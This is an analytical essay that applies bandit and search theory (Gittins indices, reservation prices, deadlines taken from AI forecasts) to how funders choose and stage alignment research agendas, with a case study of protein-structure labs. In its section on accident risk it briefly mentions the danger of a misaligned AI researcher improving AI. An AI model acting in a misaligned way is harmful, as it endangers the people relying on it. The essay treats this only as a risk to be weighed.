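An earlier version, Fershtman and Pavan (2023), also titled *Searching for “Arms”*, applies the idea to Pandora's problem and derives a reservation price for search. Suppose a call for proposals costs 0.5 and brings in one project, which costs 1 to investigate and may produce a method worth 10. With probability 0.3 the project is strong, with a 0.5 chance of success and a reservation price of 8. Otherwise it is weak, with a 0.125 chance of success and a price of 2. Leaving out delays, the reservation price of search is

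10 − (0.5 + 0.3 × 1)/(0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 4.7.

The calculation includes only strong projects, because someone holding a method worth 4.7 would not investigate a weak one. The lead should investigate a known agenda with a price of 6 before issuing a call, but issue a call before investigating one with a price of 4. Raising the price of the weak projects from 2 to 4 would not change either decision.

If later calls are as good as the first or better, the lead never needs to return to the known agenda with a price of 4, because after every disappointment another call still has a price of at least 4.7. If the chance of a strong project falls to 0.2 for the second call, the price of search falls to 10 − 0.7/0.1 = 3, and the lead should go back to the known agenda after one disappointing call. Fershtman and Pavan show that when prospects stay the same or decline with each search, the lead can decide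 on each search as if it were the last.

Their theorem allows the prospects of search to depend on past searches, but not on the date. If a funder expects better proposals next year simply because the field is growing, the search arm is restless and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires that results from existing agendas have no effect on what a search will find, but in alignment research a result from one agenda often suggests where to look for the next.

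Search is also unusual because it has an index even though the lead must decide how to use whatever turns up. Options that involve such internal choices usually have none. In an example from Fershtman and Pavan, the best use of one arm depends on what another reveals. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first pull of the first arm pays 1,000 and reveals whether that arm will pay 1 or 10 per period from then on. When first pulling the second arm, the player must choose between 100 once and 11 per period for ever. If the first arm turns out to pay 10, the player should take the 100 and go back to the first arm, for a total of 190 instead of 110. If it turns out to pay 1, going back would bring the total to only 109, so the permanent 11 is slightly better.

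## Discounting and deadlines of unknown date

A funder may care as much about a catastrophe in 2040 as about one next year, and so not value early results for their own sake. She still needs a discount factor, because alignment research helps only if a developer can use it in time. Her γ is the probability that there will still be time next year, given that there is time now. Such a deadline affects every agenda at once, so it causes less trouble for the index than a change that affects only some of them.

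### A constant risk of running out of time

Suppose that in every year there is the same probability h that the deadline arrives, whatever has happened before and whatever the team is working on. The chance that time remains after t years is (1 − h)^t. A reward rₜ in year t counts only in that case, so the expected total is

r₀ + (1 − h)r₁ + (1 − h)²r₂ + …

This is the bandit objective with γ = 1 − h, so the Gittins index is optimal for a patient funder who faces a constant risk. An impatient funder facing the same risk multiplies this γ by her personal discount factor.

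If the risk is constant, the median date of the deadline determines γ. When the median is T years away, γ^T = 0.5, so γ = 0.5^(1/T). A median two years away gives a γ of 0.71 per year, and one six years away gives 0.89.

The risk must also be independent of the research. An agenda that delays the deadline, for instance by persuading developers to slow down, raises γ for all the other agendas, but its own index omits this benefit.

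### Forecasts treated as deadlines

Nobody forecasts the date after which alignment research stops mattering, but several groups forecast milestones in AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported slightly earlier dates.

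In November the forecasts moved much further. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, a system that a company would prefer on its own to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

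The long shot with index ν = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and p = 0.2 shows how much such dates matter. With probability 0.2 it yields 1 in every period, and otherwise nothing; one period of work reveals which. The table uses one-year periods, treats each forecast as a deadline, and assumes a constant risk from 1 December 2026. The last row is an invented forecast for comparison.

| Forecast | Event | γ per year | Index of the long shot |
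|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April: median mid-2028 | Automated coder | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Lifland, April: median mid-2030 | Automated coder | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| November, low end: 35% before 2028 | AI better than top experts | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| November, high end: 65% before 2028 | AI better than top experts | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Invented: median mid-2050 | Any | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A team with a sure alternative that yields 0.5 a year should therefore try the long shot if it accepts Lifland's April date as the deadline, but not if it accepts Kokotajlo's.

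The length of the test matters as much as the date. If a quarter's work could settle the long shot's prospects, the mid-2028 deadline would give a γ of about 0.90 a quarter, and the index would be 0.71 of the full rate instead of 0.41. (Earlier examples also used a γ of 0.9 a quarter, which is a steep discount for most purposes but about right for someone with this deadline.) A team that fears an early deadline can therefore keep its long shots if it finds quicker ways to test them.

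Treating any of these events as a deadline is an assumption. An automated coder might help by making research cheaper. For a funder, the relevant date is closer to the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists this point separately from the arrival of any particular AI system. If that point came exactly a year after an automated coder, the long shot's index under Kokotajlo's April median would be 0.49 instead of 0.41. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a funder who thinks a pause is possible should expect a later deadline.

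The dates are in dispute. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He reports that, inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, superforecasters most of all.

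Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in response to the METR report. An estimate that can move so far so quickly doesn't justify a precise γ. It seems more sensible to compute the indices for several values of γ and see whether the order of the agendas changes.

### Short agendas and long ones

The order often does change when agendas pay only on completion. Weber gives the index for a job that takes a known time t and then pays r. As a lump sum, it is

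rγ^t / (1 − γ^t).

If γ is the chance that the deadline does not arrive in a given year, a project that takes t years has a γ^t chance of finishing in time, and its index is its payoff multiplied by that chance.

Suppose one agenda takes a year and is worth 10, while another takes three years and is worth 45. Both are certain to succeed if there is time.

| Median date of the deadline | Index of the one-year agenda | Index of the three-year agenda |
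|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| Mid-2030 | 46.9 | 57.2 |

Two people could agree on everything about the research itself and still disagree about which agenda to start with. The one who expects the earlier deadline should start with the short agenda, and the one who expects the later deadline with the long one.

### When the risk changes from year to year

Actual forecasts rarely imply a constant risk. Brendan Halstead's August forecast for the AI Futures Project gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. If the risk is constant within each interval, it is about 24 per cent a year until 2030 and 13 per cent a year from then until 2035.

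The estimated risk naturally falls over time for someone who is unsure how fast AI is progressing, because each year without the event is evidence that progress is slower. Suppose a lead thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 5 per cent. The probability that time remains after t years is the average of 0.5^t and 0.95^t. Her discount factor is 0.725 for the first year, 0.79 for the second and 0.85 for the third, and it continues to rise towards 0.95.

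Weitzman notes that his rule still works with random discount factors replaced by their averages, but only when the factors vary independently of everything else. Here they are not independent, because the same unknown risk applies every year. Using the average factor throughout would give 0.725¹⁰, or a 4 per cent chance that time remains after ten years, whereas the correct figure is 30 per cent.

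For the long shot, the only thing that matters about the deadline is D, the expected number of years left, counting the present one. A sure income of ν is worth νD. Trying the long shot first is worth 0.2D + 0.8(D − 1)ν, so the two are equally good when

ν = 0.2D / (0.2D + 0.8).

The lead expects to have 2 years if the risk is high and 20 if it is low, so D = 11 and the index ν is 0.73. Her median date is 2.9 years away, and a constant risk with that median would give an index of 0.54. Her index is higher because she would have many years to benefit from a success if the risk is low. A funder who looks only at a forecast's median will therefore undervalue exploration if the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

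But the 0.73 isn't a true Gittins index, because it changes while the agenda sits idle. If a year passes without the deadline arriving, the lead will think the low risk more likely, D will rise to 13.8 and ν to 0.78. Suppose her sure alternative yields 0.75 a year:

| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Try the long shot now | 8.2 |
| Take the sure income in every year | 8.25 |
| Take the sure income this year and try the long shot next year | 8.315 |

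The last plan is the best of the three, and waiting a few years longer would be even better. If the risk were constant, this could never happen, because the team would face the same choice a year later.

A rising risk has the opposite effect. A shelved agenda loses value every year, so a lead who postpones the long shot may find later that it is no longer worth trying. She might face a rising risk if she expects progress to accelerate once AI systems do most AI research.

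### A known end date

The extreme case of a rising risk is a fixed horizon, where nothing counts after a known date. A grant may end in three years, or a developer may settle its training methods on a particular day. If all rewards before that date count equally, D is simply the number of years left, and the long shot's index falls as the end approaches:

| Years left | Index of the long shot |
|---|---|
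| 10 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

In the final year, the index equals the long shot's average reward, because the team can still learn whether the agenda is good but has no time left to use the answer. Most exploration therefore belongs at the start.

The same effect can reverse a choice between a new agenda and an established one. At γ = 0.9, an untried agenda ranked slightly above one with 19 successes and 9 failures. With three quarters left and no discounting, the untried agenda's index is 0.59, below the established agenda's expected success rate of 0.667, so the team should stay with the established one.

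The Gittins theorem doesn't cover fixed horizons because every agenda loses value as the date approaches, including those nobody is working on. Scully and Terenin point out that an arm's rewards can change over time if its state includes a clock. That clock stops whenever the team stops working on the arm, so it can't track the calendar date.

Recomputing each index with the time left does not fix the rule either. Suppose four quarters remain. Agenda X takes three quarters and yields 18, while Y and Z take two quarters each and yield 11 each. X has the highest rate, at 6 a quarter against 5.5, so the index policy starts with it and gets 18. The remaining quarter is too short to finish Y or Z. A team that does Y and then Z gets 22. An index computed for X alone can't account for this, because whether the leftover time is useful depends on how long the other agendas take.

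Weitzman compares a time limit to a limit on how many boxes the searcher can open. Omega takes two periods and alpha one, so a department with two periods left has time for just one. It should choose alpha, as it would if it had money for only one.

In Scully and Terenin's example, the 18 box likewise comes first only if the searcher has time for both boxes. If she has time for only one, she should open the 14 box, which has an expected payoff of 11, compared with 10.6 for the 18 box. One-step lookahead is optimal for the last test, although it is too short-sighted at the start of a search.

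Weitzman suggests that a suitably high discount rate can capture some of the effect of a time limit, and he expects a time limit to favour less risky projects, much as risk aversion does. This works for alpha and omega, since a slightly higher interest rate puts alpha first. But discounting reduces value gradually over time, so it treats a project finishing a week before the developer's cut-off almost the same as one finishing a week after. A lead who knows the cut-off should first check which agendas can finish in time.

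### When a test could wipe out what the lead already has

When γ stands for the chance that time remains, Weitzman's rule assumes that a searcher who is still testing when time runs out loses even the best reward she has found. Whether that is true depends on the developer.

Suppose a developer has a method worth 50. A further test would cost 1 and take a year, with a 0.2 chance of finding a method worth 100. The chance that time remains after the year is 0.65. If the developer can't use the present method until testing ends, going on is worth

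−1 + 0.65 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50) = 38,

so it should stop and adopt the method now. If it can use the present method when the deadline arrives, going on is worth

−1 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 60 = 55.5,

so it should run the test. A developer that can install a method and keep looking for a better one therefore has less reason to stop early than Weitzman's formula implies. Because it collects part of the reward before the search ends, the order of reservation prices may no longer be optimal.

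### Research that could itself end the search

A general deadline poses the same risk to every project, but when the discount represents the chance of a catastrophic accident, as in Weitzman's footnote, the risk can differ between projects. With γ = 0.9 per quarter, a 5 per cent chance of an accident reduces the weight of later rewards as much as a delay of about half a quarter.

This could apply to using AI systems for alignment research, which might produce results quickly but gives those systems more influence over their successors. Lifland and colleagues warn that using a misaligned AI researcher to improve AI further would leave people in an extremely bad position.

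The gold-mining rule, which ranks mines by G/q, follows from comparing two orders. Suppose two agendas have benefits G₁ and G₂, which the lead collects at once, and probabilities q₁ and q₂ of then causing an accident that ends all research. Starting with agenda 1 is worth G₁ + (1 − q₁)G₂, and starting with agenda 2 is worth G₂ + (1 − q₂)G₁. The first total is larger when

G₁/q₁ > G₂/q₂.

Risky agendas thus tend to come late, when less work remains for an accident to interrupt. Weber's index for jobs has the same form, with rγ^t as the expected benefit and 1 − γ^t as the chance that time runs out.

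The mining machine's breakdown costs only the gold still in the ground. An accident in AI research could also destroy things that have nothing to do with the programme. If these are worth W, the expected loss from an agenda is qW, and its score becomes

(G − qW)/q = G/q − W.

The order stays the same, because every score falls by W, but an agenda is now worth doing only if G/q exceeds W. With W = 500:

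| Benefit G | Chance of an accident q | G/q | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2,000 | Yes, first |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | Yes, second |
| 30 | 10% | 300 | No |

The agenda with the largest benefit has an expected loss of 50, so a lead should reject it. A lead who used the gold-mining rule only to order the agendas would eventually carry it out.

The rule also assumes that the miner keeps the gold she has already dug out. If an accident would destroy the benefits of earlier research too, the order of the agendas doesn't matter, at least if nothing the lead learns along the way would change her list. She gets the total benefit of the list if no agenda on it causes an accident and nothing otherwise, and the chance of an accident is the same in any order, so she only has to decide which agendas to include. Each success adds to what the next accident would destroy, so the safety standard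 for further agendas should rise.

An early deadline can make risky research look more attractive. Suppose agenda A yields 10 and carries no risk, while agenda B yields 12 and has a 5 per cent chance of an accident that ends the programme. Each takes a year, and the lead collects the benefit at the start. The right score for each agenda is its benefit divided by the chance that either the deadline or an accident ends the programme during the year.

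| Median date of the deadline | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 28 | 31 |
| Mid-2050 | 345 | 155 |

With the early deadline, the programme will probably end soon anyway, so B's additional risk reduces its expected value only slightly. But if the accident would also do damage of more than about 22, A should go first even with that deadline. A lead who uses short timelines to justify a dangerous project therefore has to count the harm to people outside the programme, and the harm done if the forecast is wrong.

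All these scores are very sensitive to q when it is small. An advocate who reports an accident risk of 0.01 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent makes G/q ten times too high, and no safety record of realistic length could reveal the error. Even at the higher rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that a thousand similar projects would pass without an accident. Where the estimate of q decides whether an agenda is worth doing, it should come from someone who would not receive the funding.

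## How research organisations choose projects, and which rules do well

The most detailed record of how research organisations divide their effort comes from structural biology. Between 2000 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion on the Protein Structure Initiative, whose laboratories worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and logged their attempts in a public database. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo used this database to infer which rule the labs followed and to simulate how other rules would have performed.

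The database covers 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98 per cent of the trials failed. In the bandit model, each protein is an arm and each trial is a pull. A trial has several stages, and a failure at any stage means starting again from the beginning. Only the first success on a protein earns a reward, because a second copy of the same structure adds little.

Zhuo concentrates on the four largest labs, in California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York, which ran 85 per cent of the trials. Until 2004 the labs chose proteins largely ad hoc. From 2005 the NIH expected 200 structures a year from each lab, and they began to routinely try many proteins once and then return to the important or promising ones. The median protein had one trial, but one protein had 5,410.

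### Inferring a rule from choices

A lab's choices alone don't reveal which rule it follows. A lab that keeps working on unpromising proteins may be exploring, may be bad at predicting success, or may value something other than the number of structures. Zhuo therefore reconstructs the labs' predictions separately.

The labs had published their machine-learning methods for predicting which trials would succeed. Zhuo trained similar models on hundreds of properties of each protein, retraining them every quarter on earlier trials only. Each model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make a prediction. Zhuo used the average prediction as the lab's estimate of the chance of success, and the spread among the trees' predictions as a measure of the lab's uncertainty. A failure on one protein can also lower the estimates for similar proteins.

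The reward for a success is a baseline amount plus extra for the features that the NIH used to judge the labs, such as novelty and biomedical importance. Zhuo estimates both these amounts and the rule from the labs' choices. Each candidate rule gives every possible trial a score, and the lab runs as many of the highest-scoring trials as it has capacity for that day. The scores include a random term because no lab follows a formula exactly.

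The main candidates were these:

- **Greedy:** the expected reward of the trial.
- **Gittins:** the expected reward plus a multiple of the lab's uncertainty about it.
- **Thompson sampling:** the reward expected if the success rate were a random draw from the lab's beliefs.
- **Explore-then-commit:** one trial for every new protein, and the greedy rule after that. (In the textbook version, the team tries every arm for a fixed time and then stays with the best.)
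- **UCB:** the expected reward plus a bonus that shrinks with each trial on the protein.

The rule that fitted best at all four labs was a version of UCB. For the nth trial on a protein, its score is

expected reward + a/√n − b × (time since the last trial on that protein),

where a and b come from the lab's choices. Zhuo calls the last term time discounting, but it doesn't discount future rewards. It is a penalty on projects that the lab has left idle.

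At the California lab, a was about 25 between 2005 and 2008, in units where a novel structure was worth about 2,000. The bonus for a protein's first trial was therefore equivalent to adding 1.2 percentage points to its probability of success. Since only 0.4 per cent of the lab's trials succeeded, this was a strong preference for untried proteins.

The table gives log-likelihoods in thousands, which measure how probable each rule makes the labs' actual choices. Values nearer zero mean a better fit.

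| Rule | Fitted exploration parameters | California | Illinois | New Jersey | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | −1,349 | −678 | −653 | −738 |
| Gittins (approximate) | 0 | −1,304 | −556 | −538 | −640 |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | −1,216 | −1,550 | −1,096 | −1,333 |
| Explore-then-commit | 0 | −1,678 | −3,724 | −3,550 | −12,213 |
| Bonus proportional to uncertainty | 1 | −1,107 | −629 | −614 | −698 |
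| UCB | 1 | −533 | −271 | −197 | −338 |
| UCB with idle penalty | 2 | −213 | −158 | −119 | −286 |

Zhuo also fitted the rules to the early years of each phase and used them to predict the later ones. UCB with the idle penalty gave an average probability of 73 to 87 per cent to trials that the labs went on to run, and less than 1 per cent to trials they didn't. The greedy rule gave 49 to 64 per cent to the trials that the labs ran.

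The table understates how well explore-then-commit fits the labs' choices. The rule forbids a second trial on any protein while there are enough untried proteins to fill the day, and each forbidden trial that a lab ran lowers the rule's log-likelihood by about 690 points. On average, though, it gave the labs' actual trials a higher probability than the greedy and Gittins rules did.

### What the study can say about the Gittins index

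The Gittins rule in this comparison is an approximation by Brezzi and Lai with a fixed discount factor of 0.95 and no fitted parameters, whereas the winning rule had two parameters fitted to the labs' behaviour. Zhuo's model runs in days, and if 0.95 is a daily factor, a reward two weeks away gets less than half the weight of one today. That is extremely steep discounting for a programme lasting years. With this factor, the Gittins bonus for a protein whose estimated success rate and standard deviation are both 2 per cent is 0.32 standard deviations. With a factor of 0.998, which gives about half weight to a reward a year away, the bonus would be 0.59 standard deviations.

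The missing parameters don't explain the whole gap, though. A bonus proportional to uncertainty did much worse than UCB, even though each had one fitted parameter, and at three labs it did worse than the unadjusted Gittins rule. The labs seem to have favoured proteins they had rarely tried over proteins whose prospects were most uncertain according to the models. These results don't show whether that was a good habit.

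A more basic problem is that each protein yields a reward only once, so a success ends the project and the lab can't keep benefiting from it. If proteins were independent, and a failure never improved a protein's prospects, the best rate of return would always come from the next trial alone. Each protein's exact Gittins index would then equal the expected reward of its next trial, which is the greedy score.

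Exploration can still be worthwhile in this setting because a lab learns about similar proteins from a trial, but the Gittins index leaves out this kind of learning. The labs also ran many trials a day and constantly received new proteins, and their success rates changed as techniques improved. The study therefore doesn't test the Gittins theorem, and the poor fit of one approximation is not evidence against the index where its assumptions hold.

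### Which rules would have earned more

Other rules would have chosen some trials that no lab ran, so Zhuo simulated outcomes using success probabilities from a further set of models, trained on the complete record. The simulations keep each lab's actual daily capacity and the actual arrival dates of new proteins. The table shows total rewards for 2005 to 2015 as a percentage of the simulated total under the lab's own inferred rule.

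| Rule | California | Illinois | New Jersey | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's inferred rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy | 125 | 29 | 35 | −3 |
| Gittins (approximate) | 110 | 58 | 63 | 6 |
| Thompson sampling | 121 | 71 | 74 | 54 |
| Explore-then-commit | 128 | 57 | 54 | 63 |
| Greedy with perfect information | 178 | 191 | 228 | 303 |

In California, explore-then-commit would have raised the total by 28 per cent. At the other labs nothing on the list beat the rule already in use. Zhuo writes that greedy policies underperformed at all the labs, but the greedy rule came second in California, well ahead of the lab's own rule. (A total can be negative because the simulated labs must use all their capacity, even on proteins with a negative estimated reward.)

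The random term in the scores, rather than too little exploration, may explain why the greedy rule did so badly at three of the labs. In a separate set of simulations, Zhuo gave the labs perfect information and then added the random term back at 70 per cent of its usual size. The greedy rule lost 61 to 70 per cent of its reward at those three labs and 1 per cent in California. With perfect information there is nothing left to learn, so too little exploration can't have caused these losses. The inferred rule lost only 5 to 12 per cent at the same three labs.

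Zhuo interprets the random term as error in predicting success. On that reading, ranking projects by expected reward works very well when the estimates are good but can fail badly when they aren't. This is a useful warning for alignment funders, whose estimates are surely worse than those of a lab with thousands of past trials, but it concerns robustness to error more than the value of learning.

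Four labs are too few to show why California differs. One possible reason is that exploration left it far more capacity for its best prospects. Over the whole programme, giving every protein one trial used 11 per cent of California's trials, against 40 to 49 per cent at the other labs. California was also the only lab that would clearly have gained from ending the ad hoc pilot phase sooner. Its total would have been 43 per cent higher with explore-then-commit and a one-year pilot.

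The perfect-information row is an upper bound that no lab could have reached. Zhuo describes the gain as nearly a doubling, though it ranges from 1.8 to 3 times. Better predictions still offered a larger gain than any change of rule.

These figures have several limitations. Each is an average of only three simulation runs. The rewards reflect what the labs appeared to value, which may not be what society values. More than half of New York's successful trials have missing or misordered dates. According to *Working Papers*, a page on Zhuo's website, the journal *Management Science* rejected a 2023 version of the paper and invited a resubmission.

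### When skill grows with commitment

Protein trials don't build reliably on one another, but research agendas usually do. Balija and Sahoo (2026), in *Explore-Then-Commit with Intelligent Dynamic Expertise Amplification*, simulated research careers of 100 steps in which a researcher who stays in one field becomes more productive there. They gave each strategy to 100 simulated researchers:

| Strategy | Average total reward |
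|---|---|
| Explore for 5% of the career, then commit | 13.97 |
| Explore for 10%, then commit | 15.47 |
| Explore for 15%, then commit | 15.15 |
| Explore for 40%, then commit | 15.09 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.93 |
| UCB | 12.54 |
| Explore throughout | 11.35 |
| Never explore | 7.41 |

Exploring for 10 per cent of the career ranked first, but its lead over 15 or 40 per cent is about one standard error, so the simulation doesn't identify a best share. (Balija and Sahoo name 10 per cent in one place and 15 per cent in another. They also give the effect size in a related education experiment as both 0.03 and 3.02.) The gaps between some exploration and none are larger and more believable.

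The advantage of committing comes largely from the simulation's design, which makes rewards grow with commitment. Standard UCB does badly there because it is designed for arms whose average reward never changes.

The Gittins index was not among the strategies, and it doesn't share this weakness. An agenda's state can include the team's skill, if that skill lasts while the agenda is idle. Suppose an agenda yields 1 in its first quarter, 2 in its second and 3 in every quarter after that. With γ = 0.9, its index is 2.71 at the start, so a team should choose it over a sure 2.5 a quarter and stay with it. A UCB rule based only on the first result would underrate the agenda.

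### How people play bandits

Organisations mostly choose projects by judgement, so errors in judgement affect which projects they pursue. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, report that people explore too little when one uncertain option competes with a known one, and too much when several options are uncertain.

The first kind of experiment resembles a decision about when to give up on an agenda. Suppose an agenda has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, each quarter has a 0.2 chance of producing a result worth 5; if not, it never produces anything. A sure alternative yields 0.4 a quarter, and γ is 0.9. After two quarters without a result, the chance that the agenda is sound has fallen to 0.39, and its expected yield is below the alternative's. The team should still persist until the chance falls below 0.19, which takes seven quarters without a result,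 because a single success would prove the agenda sound and justify staying with it for good.

In laboratory versions of this problem, people respond to the value of exploring but tend to stop too soon. Hudja and Woods suggest that mistaken beliefs about exploration may be the cause.

In one of their experiments with two uncertain options, each option had a success rate drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and the game had a 4 per cent chance of ending after every choice. This is equivalent to γ = 0.96, so the Gittins index gives the best choice. In experiments of this kind, people pick the option with the lower expected reward more often than the theory predicts. A learning rule biased towards the option the person chose last fitted more subjects than any other rule, and in the best-fitting rules, choices were more random when the options were close. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*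 (2022) also notes that simple behavioural rules can sometimes fit such choices better than rules based on the Gittins index.

The excess exploration may therefore be mostly noise, which could hide the same tendency to undervalue learning. Nobody has shown that research funders behave like experimental subjects. But if they do, a research lead has most reason to distrust her instincts when she is about to drop an unproven agenda for a safe one. A simple precaution would be to write down in advance how many quarters without results she will accept.

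### From proteins to alignment agendas

The protein labs had unusually good conditions for learning by trial and error. Their funding averaged about $470 to $1,370 per trial, depending on the lab, so they could afford to try everything once. Even the New Jersey lab, which ran the fewest trials of the four, completed 133,000. By contrast, ten alignment teams that each finished a piece of work every quarter would produce 40 results a year. A single team that spent one quarter on each of ten agendas would need two and a half years, which is longer than a mid-2028 deadline would leave.

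Success was also easy to judge, because a trial either produced a structure or didn't. Alignment researchers, by contrast, often disagree about what a result shows. A rule that learns from past rewards will favour whatever is easy to score. Suppose agenda P passes its own tests in 60 per cent of quarters and agenda Q in 20 per cent, but a success with Q is worth four times as much. If a success with P counts as 1, Q is worth an average of 0.8 per quarter and P 0.6, yet a UCB rule that counted passes would settle on P.

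The evidence applies better to choices within an agenda than to choices between agendas. For example, Anthropic's AI agents tested training methods in half-hour trials that each ended in a benchmark score, which is much closer to protein work. A lead could reasonably test UCB and explore-then-commit on such searches and tune them on past data. There is no comparable data for tuning them to choose between interpretability and scalable oversight.

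Good predictions may be valuable in other fields too. The protein labs could see one another's failures and used them to improve their forecasts. Alignment groups could do something similar by publishing negative results, although a few dozen varied projects would teach them much less than a million similar trials. Sharing results can also discourage exploration. Hudja and Woods cite strong experimental evidence that people leave costly exploration to others when they can learn from it for free.

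Zhuo's study also leaves out how projects got onto the list. The NIH controlled this selection through a planning committee, nominations from other biologists and proposals from the labs, and the simulations take the resulting list as given. Scientists know of hundreds of millions of proteins, so the selection may have mattered as much as the allocation of trials. An alignment research lead may have only ten candidate projects, and finding a good eleventh could be worth more than improving how the ten are ranked.

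Funders who choose separately can also end up with too narrow a list. *If you had only one shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles) examines the risk that independent experimenters all choose the approach that looks most promising. Suppose two funders can each fund one agenda, and the two best candidates have independent success chances of 0.3 and 0.2. If both funders back the first agenda, and the second team's work duplicates the first team's, the chance of a success is 0.3. If they back one agenda each, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Two funders who used the same estimates and the same index would both back the first agenda unless they talked to each other.

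## Funding and reviewing alignment agendas in stages

Nobody appears to have published a reservation price or a Gittins index for a real alignment agenda. It is hard to tell from public documents how alignment funders stage their grants or what would lead them to withhold the next payment. The best-documented decisions of this kind come from research teams choosing their own work. Like funders, these teams must decide how much a researcher should have to explain before starting and what result should end the work.

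### What to ask for before the work starts

One answer is to ask for a theory of impact first. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, comes close to this view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he argues for tying interpretability research to objective tasks that connect to concrete safety goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), his team recommends that a focused project begin with an account of how the work would help. The researchers then choose an intermediate goal and a "proxy task" that they can try on today's models to measure progress towards that goal. This advice is for researchers, but a funder could make it a condition of a grant.

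The best argument for funding and reviewing agendas in stages is that researchers can easily spend months on interesting work that leads nowhere. When Nanda's team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, they found the work much more productive once they had a goal in mind.

The index gives reviewers a reason to ask for a theory of impact, but not to require proof that it is correct. A reviewer needs to know how good success would be and roughly how likely it is. Suppose a theory has five steps, each with an independent 0.7 chance of holding, so the chance that all five hold is about 17 per cent. If success is worth 100 and finding out costs 1, the reservation price is still 100 − 1/0.17, or about 94. A reviewer who rejected the project because every step was doubtful would turn away a project well worth testing. If success were worth only 5, the project would not be worth testing.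 The theory of impact is therefore most useful for estimating the value of success, although its advocates have a reason to inflate that estimate.

Others would leave researchers free to explore. Jack Lindsey, who leads a five-person interpretability team at Anthropic, prefers to take an interesting question and try things until he understands what is going on. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the question of what "the Assistant", the character a chat model plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They needed that pattern before they could ask whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. If they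 had needed a task from the start, they might have made no progress.

A critic who replied to the Google DeepMind post argued more broadly that it is almost impossible to give a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton or Darwin, the critic said, could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. Nanda's team concedes that this may be true and wants part of the field to work without a theory of impact. But the team thinks too many researchers already do, because many of them enjoy this work most.

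A funder can estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing what the discovery will be. If one in five of a team's past explorations led to something worth 20, and each cost 1, the next one has a reservation price of 20 − 1/0.2 = 15, whatever its subject. The estimate has to include the explorations that failed, which outsiders are less likely to hear about. Nanda's team points out that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is among the first to study each new Anthropic model. Both advantages raise the chance of finding something, so funding most other teams to explore as freely would be a worse investment.

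The third approach is to fund the work in stages and revise the theory of impact as results arrive. Nanda's team recommends this for exploratory projects, and aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. The researchers then look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may set only one more time limit. Ideally, they discuss the decision with someone outside the project.

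One project supervised by the team shows how a goal can emerge in this way. The researchers compared a model trained to reason with the model it came from, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They guessed that the original model could already reconsider a mistake but didn't do so at the right times. They checked this with a test that nobody could have specified at the outset. The original model wrote the text, and the researchers used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

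Staged funding is the closest of the three approaches to the Gittins index, which measures an agenda's value assuming the team can quit at any time. But the index doesn't justify a standard two-week limit, because the right time to stop depends on the results and on what else the team could be doing. Nanda's team accepts that the limit should be longer where results take longer to arrive, as in designing new model architectures.

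### Which part of a project to fund first

A funder who pays in stages also has to decide what the first tranche should cover. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time. Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part, but often then found a fundamental obstacle in a hard part that made the earlier work useless.

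For a project whose parts must all succeed, a precise version of the rule follows from comparing two orders. Suppose part 1 costs c₁ and fails with probability f₁, part 2 costs c₂ and fails with probability f₂, and the team stops at the first failure. The expected costs are

part 1 first: c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂

part 2 first: c₂ + (1 − f₂)c₁

The chance that both parts succeed is the same in either order, so only the cost matters. Starting with part 1 costs less when

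f₁/c₁ > f₂/c₂.

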